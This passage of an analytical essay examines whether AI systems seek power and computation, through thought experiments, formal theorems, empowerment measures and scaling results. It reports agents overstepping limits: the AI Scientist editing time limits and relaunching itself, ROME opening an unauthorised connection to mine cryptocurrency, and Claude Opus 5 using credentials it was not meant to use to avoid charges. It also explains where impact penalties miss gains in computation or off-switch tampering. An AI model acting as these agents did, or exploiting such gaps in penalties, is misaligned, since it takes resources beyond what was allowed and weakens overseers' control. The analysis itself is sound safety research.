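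| 1,000,000 | 0.50004 | 0.50020 | 0.00016 |

Extra computation is most valuable when the robot can't quite solve a problem without it. If there are 100 codes, the robot can already solve the problem, so the extra checks are wasted. If there are a million, it will almost certainly fail with or without them.

The agent also has to gain more from the computation than it gives up to get it. Under a goal that ranks one of the nine other rooms first, the purchase is worth 0.4 times the difference in value between that room and the porch, so the robot gains little if the porch is nearly as good. If the room is worth 1 and the porch 0.9, the gain is 0.04, and the robot would refuse to buy if the seller added a fee that lowered its result by 0.05.

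The robot also needs time to use the computation. If the building closes for good once the robot has had time for 100 checks, the other 400 are useless. The robot must also recognise that more checks would help. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more often, but a more intelligent agent may also have found the shortcut to the code and so not need the checks. The demand for computation at this door would therefore be strongest in an agent intelligent enough to recognise that more checks would help but not intelligent enough to have found the shortcut.

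### Would the improved agent have the same goal?

The example so far assumes that the robot's goal stays the same after the purchase. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI system couldn't count on this if it improved itself. Many people fear that a more capable AI would pursue the wrong goal and be impossible to stop, and Salib points out that an AI considering building a more capable successor has the same reason to be afraid.

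He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips and that builds a better version of itself. Suppose it copies its reward function into the new system, and the function credits each system only for its own paperclips. The two then compete for the same metal, and the new one is stronger.

Training the successor on the same reward function wouldn't be enough to give it the original's goal either, because a system can learn a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded. Perhaps the original learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. Its successor, under the same reward, might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original doesn't value paperclips as such, so it would see the successor as wasting metal. Salib cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys in levels where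 keys were scarce. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

The original AI could avoid this if it could find its own goal in its network and copy it. Salib thinks that would be about as hard for an AI as it is for people, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters. He expects AI systems to understand the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn how to give a successor their own goal. If AI systems were able to decide, progress would then stall at roughly human ability.

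Omohundro agrees that changing one's goal by accident is a serious danger, but he expects that a careful system could avoid it. Which of them is right depends on the kind of change. Salib's argument is strongest when a system trains a new network, and much weaker when a system replaces a subroutine with a faster one, since the system can test or prove that both give the same answers.

The risk an agent would accept also depends on what a successor with the wrong goal would do. Suppose the robot can install software that finds the door code in one step, raising its average result from 0.542 to 0.917, but the new version may have a different goal. If a version with a changed goal would settle in a place unrelated to the old goal, the average result for the old goal would be 1/2, and the robot should take the risk as long as the chance of a changed goal is below 90%. If the changed version would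 reduce that result to 0, the limit is 41%. Salib's argument therefore depends on the successor being dangerous to the original's goal, not merely useless to it.

Buying computation avoids most of this problem, because 400 extra checks don't require a new goal. Salib calls faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement. But he adds that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running many times faster might develop new priorities. An AI that could rent existing processors wouldn't need to build the factory.

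Budget-indexed power can't settle the dispute over goals, because it scores every budget by the same goal. A measure that accounted for Salib's worry would also have to include the probability that modifying the agent changes its goal, and nobody knows how to estimate that for a large neural network.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the usual argument that being smarter would probably help you achieve whatever you want, so AIs that can improve themselves probably will. Thorstad thinks arguments like this conflate claims that need separate support.

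Even if power or computation would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents would probably pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power or computation far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

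The count at the door supports the first claim for computation, but it supports the second only if the robot cares only about where it ends up. A robot that also objected to cheating the seller or disobeying its owner might refuse a purchase that improved its chances. These concerns could be written into its reward function, but then the rewards would not be random numbers attached to rooms, and the count of nine in eleven would no longer apply.

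A measure that takes a computation budget gives some indication of how far an agent would go, because it shows when more computation stops being useful. The robot has no use for more than 1,000 checks. Bostrom's paperclip agent would always have a use for another check if checking had no downside, but even a small penalty per check would soon stop it. Suppose the chance that it has miscounted is 10%, each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and the penalty is a millionth of the value of success. The first check is worth 0.09 and the sixth 0.0000009, so the agent stops after five. Agents with open-ended goals, such as proving as many theorems as possible, might never reach such a point. How much computation an agent would seek therefore depends on its goal and on what it gives up to get more, and seeking a lot of computation doesn't necessarily mean seeking it at humanity's expense.

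Thorstad also doubts that capable systems will have goals extreme enough to justify harming people. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if its only goal were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving people tumours for research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answers in a chat may differ from an agent's actions during a long task with access to tools. He argues more broadly that failures in simple game-playing agents, like the one that hoarded keys, don't show that systems trained on much of human knowledge will fail as badly.

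### Dreamland and shuffled goals

Thorstad's objections to the theorems also apply to counting the options that a choice leaves open. Turner and colleagues' agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is one state and the alternatives are many. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave, and the only thing that happens there is something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that optimal agents tend to go there.

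If this conclusion is right, telling AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. One could reply that a sensible agent would see no real difference between counting one sheep and counting another, but this gives up the original reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown, which was the number of states.

A version of the Dreamland objection also applies to the robot. Suppose the porch has 100 benches, the robot can settle on any of them, and the model gives each its own random reward, so that there are now 110 places to settle. The robot's favourite is a bench under 100 of every 110 goals, and in those cases extra checks make no difference to it. The purchase is sure to be better under only nine goals in 110, or about 8%, instead of 82%. If all the benches have the same reward, the figure returns to 82%. Giving the robot a budget doesn't help determine which differences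 between places it cares about, so the objection stands.

A defender of the theorems could argue that the world outside shutdown differs from Dreamland in ways that matter to many goals, since it contains people, materials and machines. That seems right, but the argument rests on a claim about the content of goals rather than on a count of states.

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of rewards. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most shuffles of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its own values, so it shuts down. The shuffles would matter if the agent could easily have had those other values. Thorstad compares this with a person who puts a small positive value on helping an old lady across the street and a large negative one on robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make the person a robber, but it doesn't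 follow that the person nearly became one. Listing more crimes the person could have committed quickly increases the number of bad shuffles without making any of them more likely.

Krakovna and Kramar's result counts only goals that fit an agent's training. This is a partial answer, because it still treats those goals as equally likely, and Thorstad argues that good training may favour the decent ones.

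The objection weakens the figure of nine in eleven more than it weakens the case for computation. An observer who knows that the robot wants the study does not need the shuffling, because the purchase improves the robot's chance of getting there. In the same way, someone who gives an AI system a hard mathematics problem already knows one goal that more computation would serve. Developers build capable systems to do hard tasks, so the observer only needs to know that the task is unfinished and that computation would help.

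### Tarsney's theorems and their limit

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects more generally to results of this kind. Thorstad reports that in *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that very capable agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people, since that might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also argues that no one can derive a troubling kind of power-seeking without substantial assumptions about what the agents want. Some definitions of power also guarantee that it is valuable. Tarsney quotes Gallow's remark that "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable".

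The triviality objection only partly applies to the door example, because the robot has to give up a room to get its checks. Doing so is a mistake when there are only 100 codes, and the definition of power doesn't guarantee that it will be worthwhile when there are 1,000. Gallow's other objection still applies, because the count relies on assumptions about what the robot could want.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* tries to identify what is true in the instrumental convergence thesis while assuming as little as possible about goals. He counts information, resources and cognitive enhancement as kinds of power, with information including what an agent learns by getting better at using the evidence it already has.

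His agents maximise expected utility. An observer who knows nothing about their goals represents those goals by a random utility function. Shuffling the outcomes doesn't change the functions' probabilities, no range of functions is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost never likes all outcomes equally. As in the earlier definition, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

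Tarsney proves that if one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, because no goal favours the smaller set and some goals favour one of the extra lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the random agent chooses it with probability 1, because it can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. He admits that treating money, energy or compute as enlarging an agent's choices in this way requires a good deal of idealisation.

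At the door, 400 free checks would give the robot every lottery it had before and some new ones, so a random robot is more likely to accept them than not. But they don't extend its choices in every direction, because a robot that likes the porch best could already stay there. If the robot has to give up the attic for the checks, neither set of lotteries contains the other, even after the outcomes are relabelled, and none of Tarsney's four power relations can rank them. The swap argument still shows that a random robot is more likely to make this trade than to refuse it. Tarsney says his relations don't cover every case of this kind.

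He answers the charge that such results are trivial by arguing that an agent that strictly gains from a larger set of choices will run some risk to get it. Suppose the robot's favourite room is worth 1, the porch 0.5 and being scrapped 0. The robot expects 0.55 with 100 checks and 0.75 with 500, so it would accept up to about a 27% risk of being scrapped in exchange for 400 more free checks.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them and face equal chances of the other nine, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes equally and hates the tenth should rule out the tenth, which raises its chance of an outcome it likes to 100%, compared with 91.7% under the other option. If the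 agent wants only one of the ten, it should make that outcome more likely, because this gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common.

Computation can be useful both to an agent that is easy to please, which would use it mostly to avoid a few bad mistakes, and to one that is hard to please, which would use it to search for a rare success. A budget-indexed measure ranks the two options only by averaging over a particular distribution of goals, and a different distribution could reverse the ranking.

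Tarsney's results are most predictive where an agent could gain nearly absolute power. Almost every goal would favour being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless the agent already expected to do very well or would lose a great deal in the attempt. The results predict much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and can rule out things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

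He leaves open how often one agent's gain in power is another's loss. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. But if the robot finds the code to the locked building, the building's owner loses 20.

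## What AI systems gain from computation, and when they have reached for it

The robot on the porch is a thought experiment, but researchers can give a real AI system a larger computing budget and see how much more it achieves. Such experiments don't show whether the system would try to get more computation on its own. The evidence on that is thinner and comes mostly from developers' reports of agents that took time or hardware nobody had given them.

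### Empowerment in language-model agents

Ordinary empowerment ignores how well an agent chooses its actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a version that depends on what the agent actually does. They study language-model agents, in which a language model reads a description of its situation, picks an action, reads the result and continues. For an agent with policy π, its effective empowerment is

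$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent takes in state $s_t$, $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, and $I$ is the number of bits of information the action gives about that later state. The score is the average over the states the agent passes through.

Suppose the robot in the study is equally likely to want the study or the bedroom. If it plans, its first move shows where it will be at every later step, which is 1 bit of information. If it wanders at random, its first move shows where it will be one step later and nothing about later steps. So better thinking can raise effective empowerment even though the building stays the same.

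This is hard to measure when observations are text. Two sentences can describe the same position in different words, and a program that counted how often each action led to each sentence would treat them as two positions. Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, converts each text into a short list of numbers. It then trains small neural networks to pick out the observation that came later from others taken from different runs, once with the agent's action as an input and once without. The difference in their scores estimates how much information the action gives about the future. In a small grid with movable boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could also calculate the answer directly, the estimates ranked positions in a similar order to the direct calculation (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

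Reasoning made the largest difference. When the researchers removed the instruction to think step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They did not compare short reasoning with long, though, and Gema and colleagues' results show that longer reasoning can make answers worse.

Memory also helped. Agents that could see their own last three responses scored about 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, against about 0.3 for agents that saw none. An ideal agent would gain nothing from this, because the puzzle shows the whole position at every step. A limited agent can probably reuse its earlier reasoning or notice that it is repeating itself.

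Larger models had more empowerment in the Qwen2.5 family, which the researchers tested at up to 72 billion parameters, but there was no clear trend with size in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. These models are old, so the effect sizes may differ in current ones.

The measure can also go wrong. In a customer-service test where every model failed almost every task, the smallest models scored highest. They kept inventing invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, so their actions carried a lot of information about what came next. In a web-browsing test, one Qwen model had high empowerment on Reddit tasks partly because it left the test site in about 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet.

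One experiment comes close to showing an agent gaining power. Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in before starting its task. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory failed. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can. A very small amount of memory therefore decided whether the agent got control of the site. But the agent logged in because its task required it, and Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power.

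### Success against budget

Measuring budget-indexed power would require a curve of achievement against computation, averaged over many goals. Nobody has measured that for a real system, but several groups have drawn the curve for a particular set of tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than evaluators usually allow. The models could keep submitting new answers until the budget ran out. The table gives the average gain across the models from the usual budget, or the top of its usual range, to the largest budget tested.

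| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
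| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

Whether the curve flattens depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, at the largest budget, it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, all six models' curves were flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, every model was still improving at 10 million tokens, and on a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving.

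In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. Extra checks at the robot's door likewise help little when the problem is very easy or very hard.

These curves can't fall, because a task counts as solved from the moment the model submits a right answer, whatever it submits later. In half the runs, the models weren't told whether their answers were right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in those runs, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it. So the published curves are close to the version of budget-indexed power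 that scores an agent at its best budget up to $b$.

Performance followed different curves when researchers made agents use their whole budget. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains, requiring each agent to keep working until it had used a set number of tokens. Accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, but for some agents it fluctuated or fell from the start. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 explored three invented worlds with limits of 25 to 150 steps. Its average score in one world peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and dropped to 6.56 with 150. In another, its score was highest with 25.

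A stronger model doing more ordinary work showed no such peak. In *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5% of the long web-browsing tasks within 100 steps, 59.5% within 150 and 76.5% within 200, and its success rate was still rising at 200 steps.

Dividing the same computation differently can also let an agent do more. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that several short sessions could beat one long session of the same total length, because an agent's progress slows as its history grows. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with two or four short ones on engineering tasks, using equal hours of hardware. The long run won nine of twelve comparisons, but the result depended on the model. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with several short ones on three of them. A modeller who gives a real agent a budget $b$ therefore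 has to specify how the agent divides it as well as its size.

### Agents that took more than they were given

A well-known case of an agent trying to extend its own limits is the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built in 2024 that proposes machine-learning experiments, edits code to run them and writes up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in some cases, when an experiment ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run it wrote code that relaunched the system, and processes multiplied until someone intervened. In a third it saved its work so often that the files took up nearly a terabyte. The developers linked these events to how little they had isolated the system from the computer it ran on. Sakana AI's website says that the system sometimes does such things "in order to increase its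 chance of success".

A LessWrong comment, *Regarding spawning instances of itself, the AI said*, offers a much more mundane explanation. The AI Scientist repeatedly edits an experiment file that starts as a template written by people, while a separate program runs the file and enforces a time limit. The commenter argues that the system seems to have changed a limit inside the experiment file. If so, it was editing the file it had been asked to edit, and its change would not have affected the limit that the separate program enforced. The commenter bases this on the released code and a screenshot, and admits that there is no way to be sure.

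*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment, supports the more mundane interpretation. The system mostly reworked templates users gave it, and it failed to carry out five of twelve ideas because it could not fix its own coding errors. Imitation may be enough to explain the rest, since language models learn from a great deal of code written by people, and programmers often raise the time limit when a script times out.

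A team affiliated with Alibaba trained an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning and described it in *Let It Flow* (2025). In an account quoted by Tom's Hardware, the developers say that ROME opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the project's processors to mining cryptocurrency. Its task instructions mentioned neither. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern, and that the unusual network traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code on its own. The developers called the events "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the behaviour set off internal security alarms.

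"Instrumental" suggests that the mining helped with something else, but it's hard to see how it could have helped with the tasks. A reward for finishing them would explain an agent taking more time much better than it explains mining. The agent may have been trying out commands that are common in its training data, with nothing in its rewards to discourage them. ROME also used the processors to make money, not to think. If anything, the mining took computation away from the training that was making ROME more capable, so the incident is poor evidence for a drive towards cognitive enhancement, even if it is evidence for a drive to acquire resources in general.

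A case from 2026 looks more like an agent getting around its budget on purpose. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models the task of improving a smaller model. Each run had a fixed allowance, usually $500, for services such as training and evaluation, and limits on which other models it could consult. In one run, Claude Opus 5 came across credentials that it wasn't supposed to use for this purpose and sent 15 successful requests to other models through them. The requests would have cost about six cents. Claude compared its remaining balance before and after, and the balance hadn't changed. Another AI system monitoring the run raised the alarm, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results.

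It seems unlikely that the agent misread the instructions, since it checked whether it was being charged. The reward explanation fits better, because the agent's job was to produce the best model it could, and access to more models would have helped. The count at the door also predicts this behavior for a limited agent, and the behavior doesn't require any interest in computation beyond the task. Meng and colleagues mention no other case of this kind in the 41 other runs they report.

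In a smaller case, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) ran machine-learning experiments on a shared cluster for its researchers, who had told it not to train models on the machines that people use to log in. It broke this rule once, early on, and the researchers then added a script that blocked such training. The agent could also have forgotten or misapplied the instruction, and there were no other violations to compare this one with.

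*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems and gives a general reason to expect more. A system that optimises hard for a stated objective will often meet it while breaking a constraint that its designers left unstated or stated badly. On this account, a time limit is an obstacle between the system and its reward. The system doesn't need a general view that computation is useful, and it would ignore a spare processor that didn't help with its current task.

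### Agents that left computation unused

None of these researchers set out to test whether agents seek computation, so there is no clean negative result. But several recorded what agents did when they had more computation than they were using, and the agents usually did nothing with the excess.

Meng and colleagues' agents could see their remaining budget at any time. Over five runs each, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 83% of its $2,500 and GPT-6 Sol spent 6.5%. GPT-6 Sol also had the lowest overall score, and on two of the five benchmarks it submitted its work without completing a single test of it. Every run ended because the agent chose to end it. When the researchers doubled the budget in four further runs, no agent used all of it. Three of these runs scored higher, two of them only slightly, but in the fourth, Claude Opus 5 spent nearly twice as much as before and scored lower.

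An agent with a strong drive to acquire computation would hardly leave 93% of its allowance unused. The agents could still have such a drive if they judged that using more would not help, and the mixed results of doubling the allowance give this some support. But GPT-6 Sol clearly had room to improve, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, used about five times as much and did better. This is only one pair of models, and they differ in more than how much they used.

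Agents in other studies also gave up early. In one long run in *Stateless Language Agents*, agents repeatedly declared that their solutions were optimal and waited, even after the researchers told them to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because they resumed the same conversation in which they had already decided to stop.

Some agents have lost computation by accident. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes four occasions when an agent shut down its own training run after claiming that the run had lasted 13 to 42 times longer than it had. The agent had confused the total time used by all the processors with elapsed time. In two of 27 trials with the coding tool Claude Code, the agent tried to stop another process but ended its own session.

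Bostrom and Omohundro's argument is about agents that understand their own situation, but the agents that made these blunders sometimes couldn't tell how long they had been running. Their failure to look after their own resources is therefore weak evidence about more capable systems. It does suggest that an incident like the AI Scientist's can come from confusion, since confused agents also make mistakes in the opposite direction, which attract much less attention.

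### AI research that AI systems lead

Self-improvement raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work it counted.

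*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) discusses an earlier Anthropic essay, which reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The essay identifies choosing which problems matter as the remaining bottleneck. Chen and colleagues cite it to frame their survey, not as evidence. In the 1,250 papers they collected, they found that a person audits the results in nearly all the work, even where the system generates its own signal of what counts as better.

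These figures show that AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI systems. They don't show that Claude wants to create a better version of itself, because people at Anthropic decide to build the next model and assign the work. If a company asked Claude to write tax software, Claude would write much of the code, but that wouldn't be evidence of a drive to make tax software. Omohundro's argument is about what a system would do if it could choose for itself.

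Meng and colleagues had AI agents try to improve a small Qwen model. The agents could change its training data, its training settings and its harness, the program around the model that gives it tools and decides when it stops. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 32% to 98% and on a software-engineering test from 18% to 50%. Part of the improvement came from the harness. When Opus 5 could change only the harness, a related Qwen model gained 17 points on the software test and 12 on command-line tasks with its weights unchanged. An optimal-policy measure would give this gain no value, but a policy-finder score would count it.

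The researchers compared lightly and heavily trained versions in ten cases, and the heavily trained version did worse in eight.

In most of these runs the agent was improving a different, weaker model, and Meng and colleagues leave open whether the improved systems would be better at making further improvements. In one run, however, the model Qwen3.8-27B worked on itself. It trained two new versions, compared them on six tasks and picked the one that raised the score from 0.58 to 0.75. On the full set of 37 tasks, that version scored 0.563, slightly below the original's 0.567.

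## Which measure a safety penalty or test should use

Developers can build a measure of power into an AI system's objective, so that the system loses reward when it gains power, or they can use the measure to test how much power a system has gained or people have lost. Either way, if the measure gives some gain in power a score of zero, the system can make that gain without losing reward or failing the test.

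### A penalty for changing what the agent could do

Attainable utility preservation is a penalty for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong goal. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a faulty reward function. Correcting the reward function afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. The equipment was useful for many other goals, so a robot that tried to preserve its ability to pursue them would have avoided breaking it.

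The designers therefore give the agent some auxiliary goals $R_1,\dots,R_n$ besides its main goal $R$. The agent compares each action $a$ with $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing for one step:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward for goal $R_i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the best policy for $R_i$. The agent maximises its main reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

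$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the auxiliary rewards' units, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the right goal. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to steer an agent away from side effects such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner.

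The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If the agent expects its designers to shut it down, hiding from them would increase its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Comparing an action with a single idle step can make the penalty for disabling an off-switch too small. Suppose the agent can disable the switch now or one step later, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting a step first is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1, although shutdown would remove nearly all of that value. An agent that learned by trial and error failed the shutdown test for this reason. The paper's remedy is to simulate each action followed by several idle steps, by which time the chance to disable the switch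 has passed.

Since $Q_{R_i}$ assumes the best policy, the penalty, like POWER, misses gains in computation. Suppose the robot on the porch has eleven auxiliary goals, one for each of the eleven places, each worth 1 if it ends up there, with no discounting. It is offered 400 extra checks without having to give anything up, and the offer lapses if it does nothing. The optimal policy succeeds at every goal with or without the extra checks, so accepting them carries no penalty. If the robot has to give up the attic to get them, the penalty is 1 for the lost room, or 0.09 after scaling, and the gain in computation adds nothing.

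The problem remains even though the agents in the experiments had to learn their value estimates. Learning moves these estimates towards the optimal values, and each agent uses the same estimates for both actions it compares.

A designer could add an auxiliary goal that rewards the robot for owning the extra processor. The robot would then be penalized for accepting the processor, but it would also be penalized for accepting a paperweight if an auxiliary goal rewarded owning one. The size of the penalty would not depend on how much the processor helps the robot think.

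### Turner's claim about self-improvement

Turner proposed the method in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The post opens by describing the method as "seemingly taking major steps to neutralize" three of Omohundro's drives: self-improvement, self-protection and resource acquisition.

This version uses a much larger set of goals, which includes every computable function that scores a history of actions and observations between 0 and 1, with more weight on simpler functions. For each function, the agent uses its model of the world to calculate an optimal value, the best score it could get on average over the next $m$ steps if it chose the best action at every step. The agent then adds up the changes that an action would cause in these values and divides the total by the change caused by a tiny reference act, such as making one paperclip.

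The argument about self-protection works with optimal values. In one of the post's examples, an agent can occupy any of three squares, with one auxiliary goal for each square, and expects with 95% confidence that a person will switch it off. Shutdown reduces every attainable value to 0, and disabling the switch keeps them all at 1, so the penalty for disabling it is 0.95. Dividing by the reference act's penalty of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9. The agent's main goal can never yield more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The penalty can also register gains in resources, because they can change what the best plan achieves.

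Better planning leaves every optimal value unchanged, so a penalty on changes in optimal value is zero when an agent improves only its planning. Turner argues that a useful self-improvement must raise the agent's capabilities for at least one step of the planning period, and that the penalty would include this rise for all the auxiliary goals. This conjecture holds only if "attainable" means attainable by the agent as it is, with its present software and hardware.

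The agent in the post also chooses its actions by exhaustive search, so it has no use for better planning and no incentive to improve its planning that the penalty would need to counteract. A real system would benefit from better planning, and the formula wouldn't stop it from pursuing it. The penalty would still register some side effects of self-improvement, such as the money or electricity it uses up.

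The post calls the claim a conjecture and lists as one of the method's flaws that the setup "doesn't allow for a formal treatment" of self-improvement.

### A perfect stand-in, or the agent itself

The existing method penalises an action according to how well a perfect maximiser could pursue many goals if it took the agent's place afterwards. A reader of Turner's 2020 talk on power described an alternative, in which the penalty would depend on how well the agent expects it would do if it were given each of those goals itself.

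The table applies both designs to the robot on the porch, which can check 100 of the 1,000 candidate codes. The robot itself would always achieve the porch goal and would achieve each room goal 10% of the time, so its scaling total is 2 instead of 11. As before, each offer lapses if the robot does nothing.

| What the robot does | Scaled penalty, perfect stand-in | Scaled penalty, the robot's own forecast |
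|---|---|---|
| Accepts 400 free checks | 0 | 2 |
| Accepts 400 checks for the attic | 0.09 | 1.85 |
| Gives up the attic for nothing | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Reads a manual that has an even chance of teaching it the one-step formula | 0 | 2.25 |

The stand-in penalty ignores cognitive gains and can also be too lenient about physical ones. Suppose a button ten steps away gives complete control of the world, control is worth 1 for every auxiliary goal, nothing else is worth anything, and γ is 0.99. A perfect maximiser would reach the button from wherever it started, so one step towards it raises each attainable value by only about 0.009. All ten steps together raise it by less than 0.1.

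Under the self-forecast penalty, the agent would expect its first step to lead to the rest, so that step would carry a large penalty. But the reader noticed that if the button lies in the same direction as the agent's ordinary task, the agent may expect to remain bound by the penalty and stop short of the button. The first step then looks harmless, so the agent takes it and ends up closer to the button.

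The self-forecast penalty also discourages learning. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, reading the manual would lower the robot's reward by 1.5, and no goal gives a reward above 1. So the robot would not read the manual even if its task were to get into the study. An office assistant with this penalty would have a similar reason not to learn the filing system, because knowing it would help with almost anything someone might ask for.

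The forecast is another weak point. The agent has to predict its own next choice, which depends on the penalty, and the penalty depends on the prediction. Using whatever the agent expects avoids this circle, but the penalty is then only as good as that expectation. If the robot believed that 400 extra checks would raise its chance of getting in from 10% to 12%, it would calculate a scaled penalty of 0.1 instead of 2. The more an agent underestimates what it could do with a faster computer, the smaller its penalty for acquiring one, and some agents in recent experiments couldn't even estimate how long they had been running.

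Developers could make the forecast themselves by testing the system at several budgets, and then penalise only changes of budget. The office assistant could then learn the filing system without penalty but would be penalised for taking extra processors. This method would miss software improvements, but it would not rely on the agent's own estimate.

### Measuring what people can do

Both penalties score the agent's abilities, although the worry behind them is about what people will be able to do. In a 2018 post, Turner considers scoring humanity's abilities directly, calls this "pretty complicated", and uses the agent's abilities as a proxy.

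Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, score people instead. They want an AI system to make human power its objective, and their measure includes human limits. The system doesn't guess what a person wants. It considers many possible goals, each of which is a set of states that the person might want to bring about, and uses a model of how someone with that goal would behave. In the model, people sometimes act from habit. Otherwise they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter β sets how reliably they do so. If $V_h(s,g)$ is the resulting probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$ from state $s$, the person's power in bits is

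$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

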